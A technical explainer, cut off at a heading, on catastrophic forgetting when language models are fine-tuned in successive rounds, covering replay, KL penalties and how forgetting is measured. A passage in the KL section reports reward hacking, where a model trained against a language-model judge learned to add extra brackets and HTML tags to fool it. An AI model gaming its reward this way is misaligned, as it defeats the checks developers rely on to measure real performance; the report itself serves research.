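# Replay and KL penalties against forgetting when language models are fine-tuned in successive rounds

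## Why does a language model forget when it is fine-tuned again?

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of much of a neural network's earlier abilities when it trains on new data. Researchers first described it in small networks in 1989. It now affects language models, which developers often fine-tune several times in a row. For example, a model fine-tuned to answer customers' questions may lose some of that skill when it is next fine-tuned to write code. The two most common remedies are *replay* (or rehearsal), which mixes examples of earlier data into the new training data, and *KL regularisation*, which penalises the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of an earlier version. A developer can instead retrain the original model on all the data gathered so far.

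### Language models and fine-tuning

A language model is a neural network that takes text and returns a probability for every *token* (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next. These probabilities depend on the network's *weights*, its adjustable numbers, of which large models have billions. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. For example, if a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to the first token of a two-token answer and 0.4 to the second given the first, the whole answer has a probability of 0.2.

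Pretraining sets a model's weights by training it to predict the next token in a very large body of text. *Fine-tuning* continues training on a smaller, more specific dataset. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the dataset pairs prompts with answers to imitate, and training minimises the *cross-entropy* loss, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to each correct token. A correct token with probability 0.25 contributes a loss of 1.39, and one with probability 0.5 contributes 0.69. The training program computes the *gradient*, which measures how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and then moves every weight a short step in the direction that lowers the loss.

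In *reinforcement learning* (RL) fine-tuning, the model generates its own answers instead of imitating ones it is given. A scoring procedure assigns each answer a number called the *reward*, and training makes high-reward answers more probable. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes two common sources of reward. One is a second model trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers, in which case the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The other is an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct.

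### Rounds, and three ways to start one

A *round* is one complete stage of fine-tuning on a new batch of data or a new objective, followed by another stage. The fully published Tülu 3 recipe starts with supervised fine-tuning on about a million examples, then trains on about a million preference pairs, and finishes with RL on about 10,000 prompts. The developers of ChatGPT and Claude have not released full details of their training, but Lambert writes that by 2026 such models go through many iterative rounds.

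Before each round after the first, the developer chooses which weights to start from and which data to train on. In *sequential fine-tuning*, the developer continues from the weights that the last round produced. The simplest way is to train on the new data alone, but a more careful developer adds a safeguard, such as replay or a KL penalty. In *retraining from initialisation*, the developer goes back to the *initialisation*, the saved model from which the first round started, and trains it on all the data gathered so far.

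Retraining from initialisation normally means restarting from a pretrained or instruction-tuned model, so it discards only the fine-tuning and does not repeat pretraining. Each restart still takes more compute than the last, because it trains on the data from every round so far. Over ten rounds that each add one equal-sized batch of data, with one pass over the data each time, sequential fine-tuning on new data processes ten batches, while restarting every time processes 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55.

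A restart can also reuse the discarded model's outputs as training data. When the Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1, it sampled answers from an earlier RL-trained checkpoint called R1-Zero and filtered them heavily. It then used more than 100,000 of them to fine-tune the pretrained model DeepSeek-V3-Base, instead of continuing from R1-Zero's weights.

### The old task drops out of the gradient

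When a round uses only new data, its loss is a sum over the new examples, so no term in the gradient depends on the old task. Training therefore takes steps that lower the new loss regardless of how they affect performance on the old task.

Two weights, w₁ and w₂, are enough to show forgetting. Both start at 0. The old task A requires w₁ + w₂ = 0, with loss ½(w₁ + w₂)², so the starting weights already solve it. The new task B requires w₁ = 1, with loss ½(w₁ − 1)². The gradient of B's loss is w₁ − 1 for w₁ and 0 for w₂, because w₂ does not appear in that loss. Training on B alone therefore moves w₁ from 0 to 1 and leaves w₂ at 0.

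| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Loss on old task A | Loss on new task B |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the start | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0.5, 0), halfway | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| (1, 0), where training on B ends | 0.5 | 0 |
| (1, −1), a solution to both | 0 | 0 |

The model could have done both tasks, since (1, −1) fits both perfectly. Training stopped at (1, 0) because B's loss was already zero there and nothing pushed w₂ down. Replay would push w₂ down by adding A's loss back into the sum, and a penalty on changed outputs can also do this.

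The same behaviour occurs in every linear model with more weights than its data can determine. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, start from the known result that gradient descent on squared error, run to convergence, reaches the solution of the current task nearest to the starting weights. In the example, (1, 0) is at distance 1 from the start and (1, −1) is at distance 1.41, so training reaches (1, 0). Evron and colleagues then prove that forgetting can be as severe as the setting permits even when one set of weights solves every task in the sequence.

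How much a model forgets depends on how the tasks relate. If B had required w₁ − w₂ = 2, its gradient would have pushed the two weights by equal amounts in opposite directions, training would have ended at (1, −1), and the model would have forgotten nothing of A. Evron and colleagues measure this relation by the angle between the directions in weight space that the two tasks constrain. Training on the second task causes no forgetting of the first if the tasks are at right angles, or if they constrain the same direction to the same value. After one pass through each task, forgetting is worst at intermediate angles, and the original A and B are at 45 degrees.

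*Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Learning*, a survey by Aleixo, Colonna and colleagues (2023), describes the general case in terms of overlapping sets. Each task has a set of weight settings that solve it, and a model keeps all its abilities only if training ends in the overlap. For A and B, the sets are two lines that cross at (1, −1). With many tasks and billions of weights, the overlap is much harder to find. The survey cites a 2020 proof by Knoblauch and colleagues that the general problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case efficiently.

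Freezing both weights at (0, 0) would keep the old task, A, solved forever, but it would also prevent the model from learning the new task, B. Researchers call a model's remaining capacity to learn the new task its *plasticity*, and every safeguard against forgetting has to leave enough of it.

### From addition sums to language models

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen named the problem in 1989. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, describes their best-known experiment. They trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve the number one until it answered all of them correctly, and then on the 17 sums that involve the number two. Within one to five learning trials on the second set, accuracy on the first had fallen from 100% to 20%. Five trials later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth trial the network answered none of the old sums correctly.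 People also forget a first list of word pairs when they learn a second, but gradually, and this contrast troubled psychologists who used such networks as models of human memory.

McCloskey and Cohen attribute forgetting to the single set of weights that all the patterns share, which also allows a network to generalise. French adds that the weight space of real networks, unlike a smooth two-weight bowl, contains cliffs, where even a small change in the weights can radically disrupt what the network had learned. Researchers began to study rehearsal in neural networks a few years after they began to study forgetting. Aleixo and colleagues trace it to work that Robins published in 1993 and 1995, in which a network repeated an earlier task while learning a new one.

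Pretrained language models forget when they are fine-tuned, although an early result suggested they might not. McRae and Hetherington reported in 1993 that catastrophic interference disappeared from a network's later learning if the network had first trained on a random sample from a highly structured domain. Language is such a domain, and pretraining uses such a sample on a very large scale. In the experiments of *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), however, supervised fine-tuning lowered scores on general capabilities by an average of 33.2 percentage points. The worst of three models fine-tuned for nutrition, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, went from acknowledging 99.6% of queries that were not about food to acknowledging 10.7%.

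Other recent evidence shows less forgetting. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 30 combinations of model and training method, most of them released by large developers, on 12 public benchmarks. It found mostly low-to-moderate forgetting, with the heaviest losses on questions about culture and general knowledge. The breadth of the training data probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. In the 2025 sample, the OpenThinker models, trained on a mixture of domains, forgot a low-to-moderate amount, while the OpenCodeReasoner models, trained on a narrower set, forgot a lot. A nutrition assistant's training data is narrower still. But these were finished models of different designs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of breadth.

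### How researchers measure forgetting

The basic measurement is a score on an old task before and after training on a new one. Over a series of rounds these differences need an average. Lu, He and colleagues (2026), in *MSSR*, use a common one. Write a(t, i) for the score on task i after round t. For each task except the last, take its score just after its own round and subtract its score after each later round. Keep the largest of these drops, and average them over the tasks:

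F = 1/(T − 1) × Σᵢ maxₜ₍ₜ>ᵢ₎ [a(i, i) − a(t, i)], with i running from 1 to T − 1.

Suppose a model scores 80 on the first task after round 1, 62 after round 2 and 70 after round 3. On the second task, it scores 75 after round 2 and 69 after round 3. The largest drops are 18 and 6, so the average forgetting is 12 points. If we used only the final scores, the drops would be 10 and 6 and the average would be 8, because the first task's score partly recovered in round 3. In their theory, Evron and colleagues instead define forgetting as the current model's average loss over all tasks seen so far.

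A benchmark score is an average over questions, so it can hide losses completely. If a model forgets the answers to 15 questions out of 100 and learns the answers to 15 others, its score does not change. Harmon and colleagues therefore count answers that turned from right to wrong separately from those that turned from wrong to right. On multiple-choice tests, they also subtract the flips expected from luck alone. For example, accuracy on a test with four options might fall from 80% to 70%. If the model guesses evenly among the options when it does not know an answer, getting 20% of questions wrong before training implies that it guessed about another 6.7% correctly. It gets 30% wrong after training, so chance accounts for right-to-wrong flips on about 2% of questions (0.067 × 0.3). If 16% of all answers turned from right to wrong, the corrected forgetting is 14%, although the score fell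 by only 10 points. The correction assumes that guesses are uniform and that guesses before and after training are independent. Real models will meet these assumptions only roughly.

Averages over tasks have the same weakness, and averages over repeated training runs add another. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the worst average change on any task from the average of the worst change within each run. If one run loses 20 points on only the first of two old tasks, and another loses 20 points on only the second, the worst average change is a 10-point loss, but the average worst change is a 20-point loss. The second figure matters to anyone who has to deploy a single model.

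A model can also score lower on a test without having lost the knowledge being tested. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of models fine-tuned to reason in Greek, found a 3-point deficit on commonsense questions in all 12 fine-tuned models, but this was an artefact of how the test elicited answers. Similarly, some of the code-trained models studied by Harmon and colleagues answered with a number where the test required a letter, or put the answer inside Python code. Such models have become worse at following the required format, but they may still have the knowledge that the test was meant to measure.

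When a score falls, training may have erased the ability or only stopped the model from showing it. In early work on this question, Hetherington and Seidenberg measured how quickly a network could relearn material it seemed to have forgotten. Relearning was often very fast, but later work found cases where it was not.

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, distinguished suppression from erosion using an artificial grammar whose rules they knew exactly. They pretrained small models on text from the full grammar, then fine-tuned them without replay on text that used only half of the rules. The omitted rules' share of the output soon fell from one half to nearly zero. Yet for orders of magnitude more training steps, the models could still interpret those rules when they appeared in a prompt, and their internal representations of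 them barely changed. The time to suppression grew in inverse proportion to the learning rate (the size of each training step), and the time to erosion grew with its inverse square. Halving the learning rate would therefore double the time to suppression and quadruple the time to erosion. A model pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one behaved similarly.

Larger models show signs of suppression too. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes a model that learned facts one after another over twenty updates. The model could no longer answer any strict question about 54 of the facts. Of its 327 wrong answers about them, 225 (68.8%) contained material from a fact learned later. This suggests that newer facts interfered with older ones that may still have been stored, but wrong answers alone cannot prove it.

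### KL divergence

Test scores register only the abilities that somebody thought to test. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* compares the probabilities of two models directly and needs no answer key. For two distributions P and Q over the same possible answers x, it is

KL(P || Q) = Σₓ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)].

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Its unit is the *nat* when the formula uses natural logarithms. The formula weights each answer by its probability under P, the distribution named first, so the order of the distributions matters.

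Let the *reference model*, a frozen earlier version, answer a question with "yes" half of the time and "no" half of the time. After another round of fine-tuning, the current model answers "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with probability 0.1. The *forward* KL divergence puts the reference first:

KL(reference || current) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51 nats.

The *reverse* KL divergence puts the current model first:

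KL(current || reference) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats.

The gap between the two divergences widens as the current model's probability of answering "no" falls. At a probability of 0.01, the forward divergence is 1.61 nats and the reverse is 0.64. As the probability approaches zero, the forward divergence grows without limit, while the reverse never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69.

A language model has too many possible answers to sum over, so training programs estimate the KL divergence from samples. They sample answers from the reference model to estimate the forward divergence, and from the current model to estimate the reverse divergence. An answer that the current model has almost stopped giving will rarely appear in the current model's samples, however often the reference model gives it.

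## How does replaying earlier data prevent forgetting?

Forgetting starts when the old task drops out of the gradient, and replay puts it back.

### The algorithm

A training program works through the data in *batches*, small groups of examples, and updates the weights after each one. Replay changes what goes into a batch:

1. The developer keeps a *store* (or buffer) of examples from earlier rounds.
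2. For each batch, the program draws some examples from the new data and some from the store.
3. It computes the average loss on each group and adds them: total loss = new loss + λ × replay loss. The factor λ is the *replay weight*.
4. It computes the gradient of the total and updates the weights.
5. After the round, the developer adds some or all of the new examples to the store. If the store is full, older examples have to make room.

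*Rehearsal revealed* (Verwimp, De Lange and Tuytelaars, 2021) distinguishes this procedure's *storage policy*, which determines which examples enter the store, from its *retrieval policy*, which determines which stored examples enter a batch. The paper's version updates the store after every batch, which suits data that arrives in a continuous stream.

Developers can replay earlier data only if they still have it. Otherwise, they can replay a substitute, such as text that the model itself generates. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), this eliminated forgetting in a very small model trained on four simple tasks in turn.

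### Replay in the two-weight example

In the earlier example, the old task A required w₁ + w₂ = 0 and the new task B required w₁ = 1. Training on B alone went from (0, 0) to (1, 0), where A's loss was 0.5. With replay, the total loss is

½(w₁ − 1)² + λ × ½(w₁ + w₂)².

Its gradient is (w₁ − 1) + λ(w₁ + w₂) with respect to w₁ and λ(w₁ + w₂) with respect to w₂. Training settles only where both are zero. The second is zero when w₁ + w₂ = 0, which reduces the first to w₁ − 1, so w₁ must be 1. Training therefore settles only at (1, −1), which solves both tasks.

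The table follows the weights when λ is 1 and each step moves them by half the gradient.

| Step | Weights (w₁, w₂) | Loss on old task A | Loss on new task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | (0.5, 0) | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 2 | (0.5, −0.25) | 0.031 | 0.125 |
| 3 | (0.625, −0.375) | 0.031 | 0.070 |
| 10 | (0.913, −0.859) | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| 20 | (0.990, −0.983) | 0.00002 | 0.00005 |

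Replay has no effect on the first step because task A's loss starts at zero, so its gradient is also zero. w₂ begins to move only after training on B has moved w₁ away from A's solution. The loss on A therefore rises before it falls. Large networks show the same pattern.

Any positive λ leads to (1, −1) here, because that point solves both tasks. When tasks conflict, λ sets the compromise. If the new task instead required w₁ + w₂ = 1, no weights could satisfy both tasks, and training would end at w₁ + w₂ = 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, the loss is 0.125 on each task. Raising λ to 3 lowers the old task's loss to 0.03 and raises the new task's loss to 0.28.

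### The replay ratio and the replay weight

The *replay ratio*, ρ, is the number of replayed examples per new example. It affects training in some of the same ways as λ, and the two are easy to confuse.

Suppose a batch contains 90 new examples and 10 replayed ones, so ρ is about 0.11. If the program averages the loss over all 100 examples, the old data contributes one ninth as much as the new data, so ρ also sets their relative weight. If the program averages the two groups separately and sets λ to 1, the groups have equal weight, and each old example counts nine times as much as a new one.

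Raising either ρ or λ pulls the model harder towards its old behaviour. A higher ρ also adds more varied old examples to each batch, which makes the estimate of the old loss less noisy, but processing them takes extra compute. A higher λ needs no extra compute, but it amplifies whatever the few replayed examples happen to contain. A developer who combines replay with a KL penalty has to tune ρ together with the penalty's coefficient, β.

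Papers define the replay ratio differently, so their figures are not always directly comparable. Lu and colleagues use λ both for the weight on the replay loss and for the proportion of old examples in a batch. Others report replay as a share of all training examples, where 50% is a ρ of 1 and 75% is a ρ of 3.

### Early results with language models

Scialom, Chakrabarty and Muresan (2022) gave an influential early demonstration of replay in *Fine-tuned Language Models are Continual Learners*. They started with two versions of T0, an instruction-following model made by fine-tuning Google's T5 on 50 datasets. One version had 3 billion parameters (weights) and the other had 11 billion.

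They first trained T0 on one new task at a time: simplifying text, writing haiku, or writing headlines that contain a given word. Each time, they replayed 0%, 0.25% or 1% of the old data. They measured forgetting on 12 other datasets that T0 could handle without having trained on them. Without replay, the model catastrophically forgot how to do these tasks. Replaying 0.25% kept its scores almost perfectly stable, and replaying 1% kept them unchanged. The model learned the new task equally well with all three amounts.

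They then taught T0 eight new tasks in sequence with 1% replay, adding 1% of each new dataset to the store as they went. The new tasks included answering questions about COVID-19 from memory and writing tweets in the style of a named author. After the eighth round, the 11-billion-parameter model's score on the 12 datasets had fallen from 65.6% to 64.4%, and the smaller model's from 48.2% to 46.6%. Scialom and colleagues also compared the score on each new task with the score just after fine-tuning on it. Overall, the larger model kept 99.8% of its best performance and the smaller one 98.0%. Reversing the task order gave the smaller model similar results.

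The store never contained examples from the 12 datasets, so replaying some old tasks also protected others. This is good evidence that replay can preserve general abilities as well as the stored answers.

The 1% refers to 1% of each old dataset, or 1,000 examples from each of 50 datasets. A round had 100,000 new examples, so by this description there was about one replayed example for every two new ones (ρ near 0.5). Mixing in one old example for every hundred new ones (ρ = 0.01) would be a much weaker version of the experiment.

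Scialom and colleagues say that the rehearsal proportion is the only new hyperparameter (a setting that the developer chooses) in their method. This simplicity is a large part of replay's appeal, but the existing settings may still need adjusting. The larger model's validation scores were unstable, so the researchers cut its learning rate to a tenth and switched optimisers.

They attribute the success to pretraining. The original T5 models, even a small one, also retained new tasks well without T0's instruction tuning. A model of the same design with random initial weights did not, but it barely learned the tasks, so it is weak evidence about whether pretraining protects a skill once a model has acquired it.

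Developers still use replay. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a model built on Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, whose post-training data is public. Jupiter-N's developers replayed a subset of that data, along with answers generated by the unmodified Nemotron model.

### Choosing what to store and what to replay

The simplest retrieval policy is *uniform sampling*, which gives every stored example the same chance of being selected. If the developer keeps all the old data, they don't need to make any other decisions.

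A store of fixed size also needs a rule for choosing which examples to keep, and a common one is *reservoir sampling*. The store keeps the first k examples. After that, the n-th example enters with probability k/n and replaces a stored example chosen at random. With a store of 1,000, the 5,000th example has a 20% chance of entering. This keeps the store a uniform sample of everything so far. Before the n-th example arrives, each earlier example is in the store with probability k/(n − 1). A stored example stays with probability (n − 1)/n, and the product is k/n, the same as for the new example. The method works even when the total amount of data is not known in advance. It gives a large round more places than a small one, whereas Verwimp and colleagues divide the store equally among tasks.

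Uniform sampling wastes compute on old examples that the model still gets right. Bai, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *An Efficient Rehearsal Scheme for Catastrophic Forgetting Mitigation during Multi-stage Fine-tuning*, concentrate on *collateral damage*, the old examples that the earlier model answered correctly and the current one gets wrong. Finding them also takes compute, because the program has to run the model on each example it checks. Bai and colleagues count this as a third of the compute needed to train on the example. If a method scores twice as many examples as it keeps, the compute for training on 100 random examples is enough to select and train on only 60.

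Their method, mix-cd, avoids this cost by reusing results that training produces anyway:

1. It divides the old data into bins, for example by language or by the earlier model's loss.
2. Whenever it replays examples, it counts how many came from each bin and how many of those the model now gets wrong.
3. It draws the next examples from each bin in proportion to the bin's size times its error rate.

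If two bins are equally large and the model has forgotten 30% of one and 10% of the other, three quarters of the next replayed examples come from the first.

Bai and colleagues tested mix-cd on text classification, question answering and translation, giving each method the same total compute. On all three, mix-cd gave a better trade-off between old and new tasks than uniform sampling and replayed at least twice as many forgotten examples. They report the gain as curves, not as a single figure. Methods that spent part of their compute scoring examples did no better than uniform sampling. Methods that chose examples before the round began did worst, because they selected them without information about what the new task would damage. The models were small ones released between 2018 and 2020, so the gain may not carry over unchanged to current models.

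Lu and colleagues tested newer models. Their method, MSSR, borrows from research on human memory and gives every stored example a *memory strength*, m, which starts at 1 and decays between replays:

m ← m × exp[−(α + γφ)/S].

Here α is a basic rate of forgetting, φ rises with the model's loss on the example, γ sets how much that loss matters, and S is the example's stability. Replaying an example resets m to 1 and normally increases S, so m decays more slowly afterwards. The program favours examples with low memory strength. Over time, it spaces the replay sessions further apart and makes them smaller.

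The main experiment fine-tuned three models on general instructions, then school mathematics, then competition mathematics. The scores below are averages over a general-knowledge test and the two mathematics tests after the last round.

| Model | No replay | Uniform replay | MSSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 48.5 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.5 | 53.0 | 54.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.1 | 52.8 | 54.5 |

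MSSR's average scores were 1.4 to 1.7 points higher than those of uniform replay, and it took about 5% more time. The averages include the task the model had just learned, so they reflect new learning as well as retention. The table also doesn't show the spread across repeated runs, so differences of a point or two are hard to interpret.

A longer sequence of eleven tasks produced larger but less regular effects. On the first task, classifying news, Qwen ended with 62.2% without replay, 76.4% with uniform replay and 78.1% with MSSR, so most of the gain came from replaying any examples at all. On ARC, a set of science questions, the scores were 38.5%, 43.2% and 56.9%, so most of the gain came from choosing which examples to replay. Llama's news score was slightly lower with uniform replay than with none. Uniform sampling is a sensible default, and the evidence for more selective replay is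 promising but not yet strong.

The amount of replay can also change during training. *Replay on Demand* (2026) compares the current model's loss on replay data with the pretrained model's loss on the same data, and replays more when the gap grows. This method reacts only to forgetting that shows up in the replay data, so abilities the data does not cover can still disappear unnoticed.

### Replay can improve the new task

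Replaying examples of old tasks takes up compute that could go to the new one. Bai and colleagues found that, with total compute fixed, uniform replay preserved performance on the old task but lowered it on the new one. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that replay can instead improve performance on the new task.

Kotha and Liang trained models with 150 million parameters on 4 billion tokens. Nearly all of this was generic web text, and only 4 million tokens came from the target domain, which was mathematics, code or instruction following. The standard approach trained on all the web text first and then made several passes over the target data. The alternative mixed web text into the second stage and shortened the first to keep the total number of steps the same. For this replay, they drew fresh web text of the same kind instead of repeating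 documents from the first stage.

*Data efficiency* is how many times more target data the standard approach would need to match the loss that replay achieves on unseen text from the target domain. The best amount of replay gave a data efficiency of 1.87 for instruction following, 1.49 for mathematics and 1.09 for code. For instruction following, the standard approach would therefore need about 7.5 million target tokens to match 4 million with replay.

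The gain depended on how new the target domain was to the model. If the first stage already contained 75% of the target data, replay no longer helped and sometimes hurt. Kotha and Liang therefore recommend replay mainly for domains that are rare in pretraining, and they tested two such domains on 8-billion-parameter Llama models. Replaying general instruction data while teaching a model to navigate websites improved accuracy by up to 4.5%, and replaying web text while teaching a model Basque improved accuracy on reasoning questions by up to 2%. These larger tests added replay data without reducing the target data. A run in which half of the steps are replay therefore takes twice as many steps as one without replay, so some of the improvement could come from longer training.

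Kotha and Liang offer two possible explanations. The first is a spike in the training loss in the first few steps of fine-tuning. Replay makes the change of data less abrupt and gives the model more steps to recover. The second is overfitting, in which a model fits accidental features of a small dataset. They reproduced overfitting in a linear regression with 400 weights and fewer target examples than weights. A model fitted only to the target examples also fitted their noise, and mixing in earlier data reduced the error. Penalising large weights worked even better in the regression, but the equivalent penalty did little for the language models, so the overfitting explanation is incomplete.

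These results are compatible with the apparent drawback of replay in the experiments by Bai and colleagues. When new data is plentiful and compute is fixed, replay takes the place of useful training on new data, but if new data is scarce, replaying old data may help more than another pass over the same few new examples.

### A model can memorise a small store

If the store of earlier examples is small, the model trains on the same ones repeatedly. It could learn to answer only those examples while forgetting the rest of the task.

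Verwimp and colleagues found that models trained with replay overfit the stored examples, at least in part. They trained image classifiers on sequences of five tasks and stored 50 or 100 examples per task. The loss on the stored examples stayed close to zero, while the loss on unseen examples of the same old tasks rose. Replay still beat plain fine-tuning by 60, 9 and 7 percentage points of average accuracy on three benchmarks of increasing difficulty.

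They explain both results using the loss landscape over all possible weights. After the first task, the model is in a low-loss region, a connected area where it performs that task well. Replay keeps the model in the low-loss region for the stored examples, which overlaps with the region for the whole task. But training on the new task moves the model towards the edge of the region, where the loss on a few examples is a poor estimate of the true loss. The model can then leave the region for the whole task while still being just inside the region for the stored examples.

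Based on this account, Verwimp and colleagues tried a correction that takes little compute. After each round, they trained the model for 10 or 20 more steps on the store alone, to move it back from the edge. On handwritten digits, with a store of 100 examples in total, average accuracy rose from 72.9% to 82.3%. The gains on two harder benchmarks were 0.7 and 4.1 points. Enlarging the store to 1,000 examples helped more, raising accuracy on the digits to 90.2% without the extra steps.

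For language models, a larger store is usually easy to arrange. Bai and colleagues put the price of storage at about 2 cents per gigabyte and assume that the developer keeps all earlier fine-tuning data. The T0 results also suggest that the model did more than memorise its store, because it kept its scores on 12 datasets that were never in it. Memorisation remains a concern where privacy rules or licences limit what a developer can keep. Raising λ to make up for a small store is likely to make memorisation worse, because it puts more weight on the same few examples.

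### Accuracy can drop at the start of a round

For a long time, researchers tested models on old tasks only at the end of each round. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, tested image classifiers after every training step and found that, even with replay, accuracy on old tasks fell sharply in the first steps of a round and then recovered, often only partly. They named this drop the *stability gap*.

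Accuracy on old tasks can fall much lower during training than the final average shows. On a sequence of 20 image-recognition tasks, the final accuracy averaged 32.9% over all tasks, but the lowest accuracy that each old task reached averaged 0.5%. Testing every 1,000 steps instead of every step gave an average low point of 3.6%, so infrequent tests miss some of the drop. The gap between the final average and the average low point also grew as the tasks became less alike. In an experiment with rotated digits, increasing the rotation between tasks from 10 to 80 degrees lowered the final average by 6.6 points but the average low point by 25.1, from 94.3% to 69.2%.

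De Lange and colleagues attribute the drop to the effect seen in the first step of the two-weight example. A model that has just finished learning the old tasks has almost no loss on them, so the replayed examples produce almost no gradient and the new task controls the first updates. The replay gradient grows large enough to correct these updates only after they have done some damage, so replay works partly by making the model relearn what it has just lost.

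Smaller steps and a larger λ reduce the drop but don't remove it. In the two-weight example with λ = 1, the old task's loss peaked at 0.125. It would peak at 0.038 with extremely small steps, and at 0.001 with both extremely small steps and λ = 10. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) shows that the drop occurs even when the model keeps all the old data and trains on it alongside the new, and concludes that better replay alone cannot prevent the drop. According to *Chunking* (2023), it can occur even without a change of task, when each new batch of data comes from the same distribution as the last.

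Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers. *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024) cites a similar effect in language models during continued pretraining, and Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026) found it in reinforcement learning in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*. The loss spike that Kotha and Liang saw at the start of fine-tuning may be related. In their experiments, a higher learning rate made the spike larger but the final loss lower, so a large early drop in performance does not necessarily lead to a worse model.

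If users receive just the checkpoint from the end of a long round, the gap is a temporary drop that only wastes some compute. It matters more for a system that learns while in use, or for a round so short that training stops before the model has recovered.

Harun and Kanan (2023), in *Overcoming the Stability Gap in Continual Learning*, treated the gap mainly as a waste of compute. They taught an image classifier that knew 1,000 categories another 365, in five rounds. With ordinary replay, accuracy on the original categories had not fully recovered after 3,000 updates in a round. They suspected that this was because the initial loss on the new categories was very high and the weights were too free to change. To lower the initial loss, they gave the new categories better starting weights and used training targets closer to the model's existing predictions. To limit changes to the weights,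 they froze the output weights for old categories and trained the inner layers through LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed during the round and learns a small correction to them. The combination greatly reduced the gap and needed 16.7 times fewer updates than training on all the data together. Language models normally keep the same vocabulary from round to round, so the measures for new output categories do not carry over directly, but LoRA and the modified targets can.

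## How does a KL penalty keep a model close to an earlier one?

Replay needs examples from earlier rounds, or a substitute for them. A KL penalty instead uses the earlier model as the record of what to keep.

### The two objectives

In supervised fine-tuning, the program minimises

new loss + β × KL(current || reference).

In RL, it maximises

reward − β × KL(current || reference).

The reference is a frozen copy of an earlier model, and β is the *KL coefficient*. At β = 0 there is no penalty. As β grows, the model stays closer to the reference and learns less of the new task.

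Few developers use the supervised version. Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* that more should. They found values of β that greatly reduced the loss of general knowledge without hindering the new task.

The penalty is much more common in RL, where it also serves to stop the model from exploiting errors in a learned reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a model may do this, which is called *reward hacking*, if it is trained only to maximise that reward. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics, using another language model to judge its answers. The model's true accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without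 a penalty but rose to 55.5% with one. A smaller model in the same experiments learned to add extra brackets and new HTML tags, which fooled the judge.

### Computing the penalty token by token

An RL program estimates the divergence in four steps:

1. The current model generates an answer.
2. Both models process the finished answer once and return the probability of each token given the tokens before it.
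3. For each token, the program subtracts the reference's log-probability from the current model's.
4. It adds up the differences, and averages the totals over many answers.

Suppose the current model gives the two tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and the reference model gives them 0.25 and 0.5. The differences in log probability are ln(0.5/0.25) = 0.69 and ln(0.4/0.5) = −0.22, so this answer contributes 0.47 nats to the estimate of the KL divergence. A single answer can contribute a negative amount, although the true divergence is never negative.

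The reference model adds a forward pass (a run of the network without a weight update) for every batch. Riemer and colleagues count this as 50% more compute than ordinary fine-tuning, assuming forward and backward passes take equal amounts. The program must also hold two models in memory. LoRA avoids the second copy, because switching off the learned correction turns the current model back into the reference.

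The program can either subtract the total of these differences from the reward or add a penalty for each token directly to the loss. Zhang and Ba (2026) show in *EMA Policy Gradient* that the two methods are not equivalent. Subtracting the total from the reward penalises each token for its own divergence and that of every later token, while the penalty in the loss covers only the token's own divergence. Only the first method gives the exact gradient of the RL objective above, but they recommend the second for reasoning models, whose answers are very long and whose rewards are reliable.

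The objectives leave the developer three choices: the direction of the divergence, the inputs on which to measure it, and the reference model.

### Which direction?

The reverse divergence, used in both formulas above, penalises the current model for giving answers that the reference rarely gives, whereas the forward divergence penalises it for dropping answers that the reference often gives.

In the earlier yes-or-no example, the reverse divergence never exceeded 0.69 nats. With β = 0.1, the penalty for dropping the answer "no" entirely is therefore at most 0.07 units of reward, which a modest reward for "yes" can outweigh. A forward penalty has no upper limit.

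A developer can also use the forward direction without intending to. GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm, estimates the divergence at each token as w − 1 − ln w, where w is the reference's probability for the token divided by the current model's. This estimate is never negative, and its average is the reverse divergence. But Zhang and Ba show that if the program differentiates this estimate directly, the average gradient is that of the forward divergence. Training then follows the forward direction even though the logged value is an estimate of the reverse divergence. They offer corrected estimators that get both the value and the gradient right.

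The direction of the KL divergence matters only when the two models differ a lot. If the probability of "yes" moves from 0.5 to 0.55, the divergence is 0.0050 nats in either direction.

### On which inputs?

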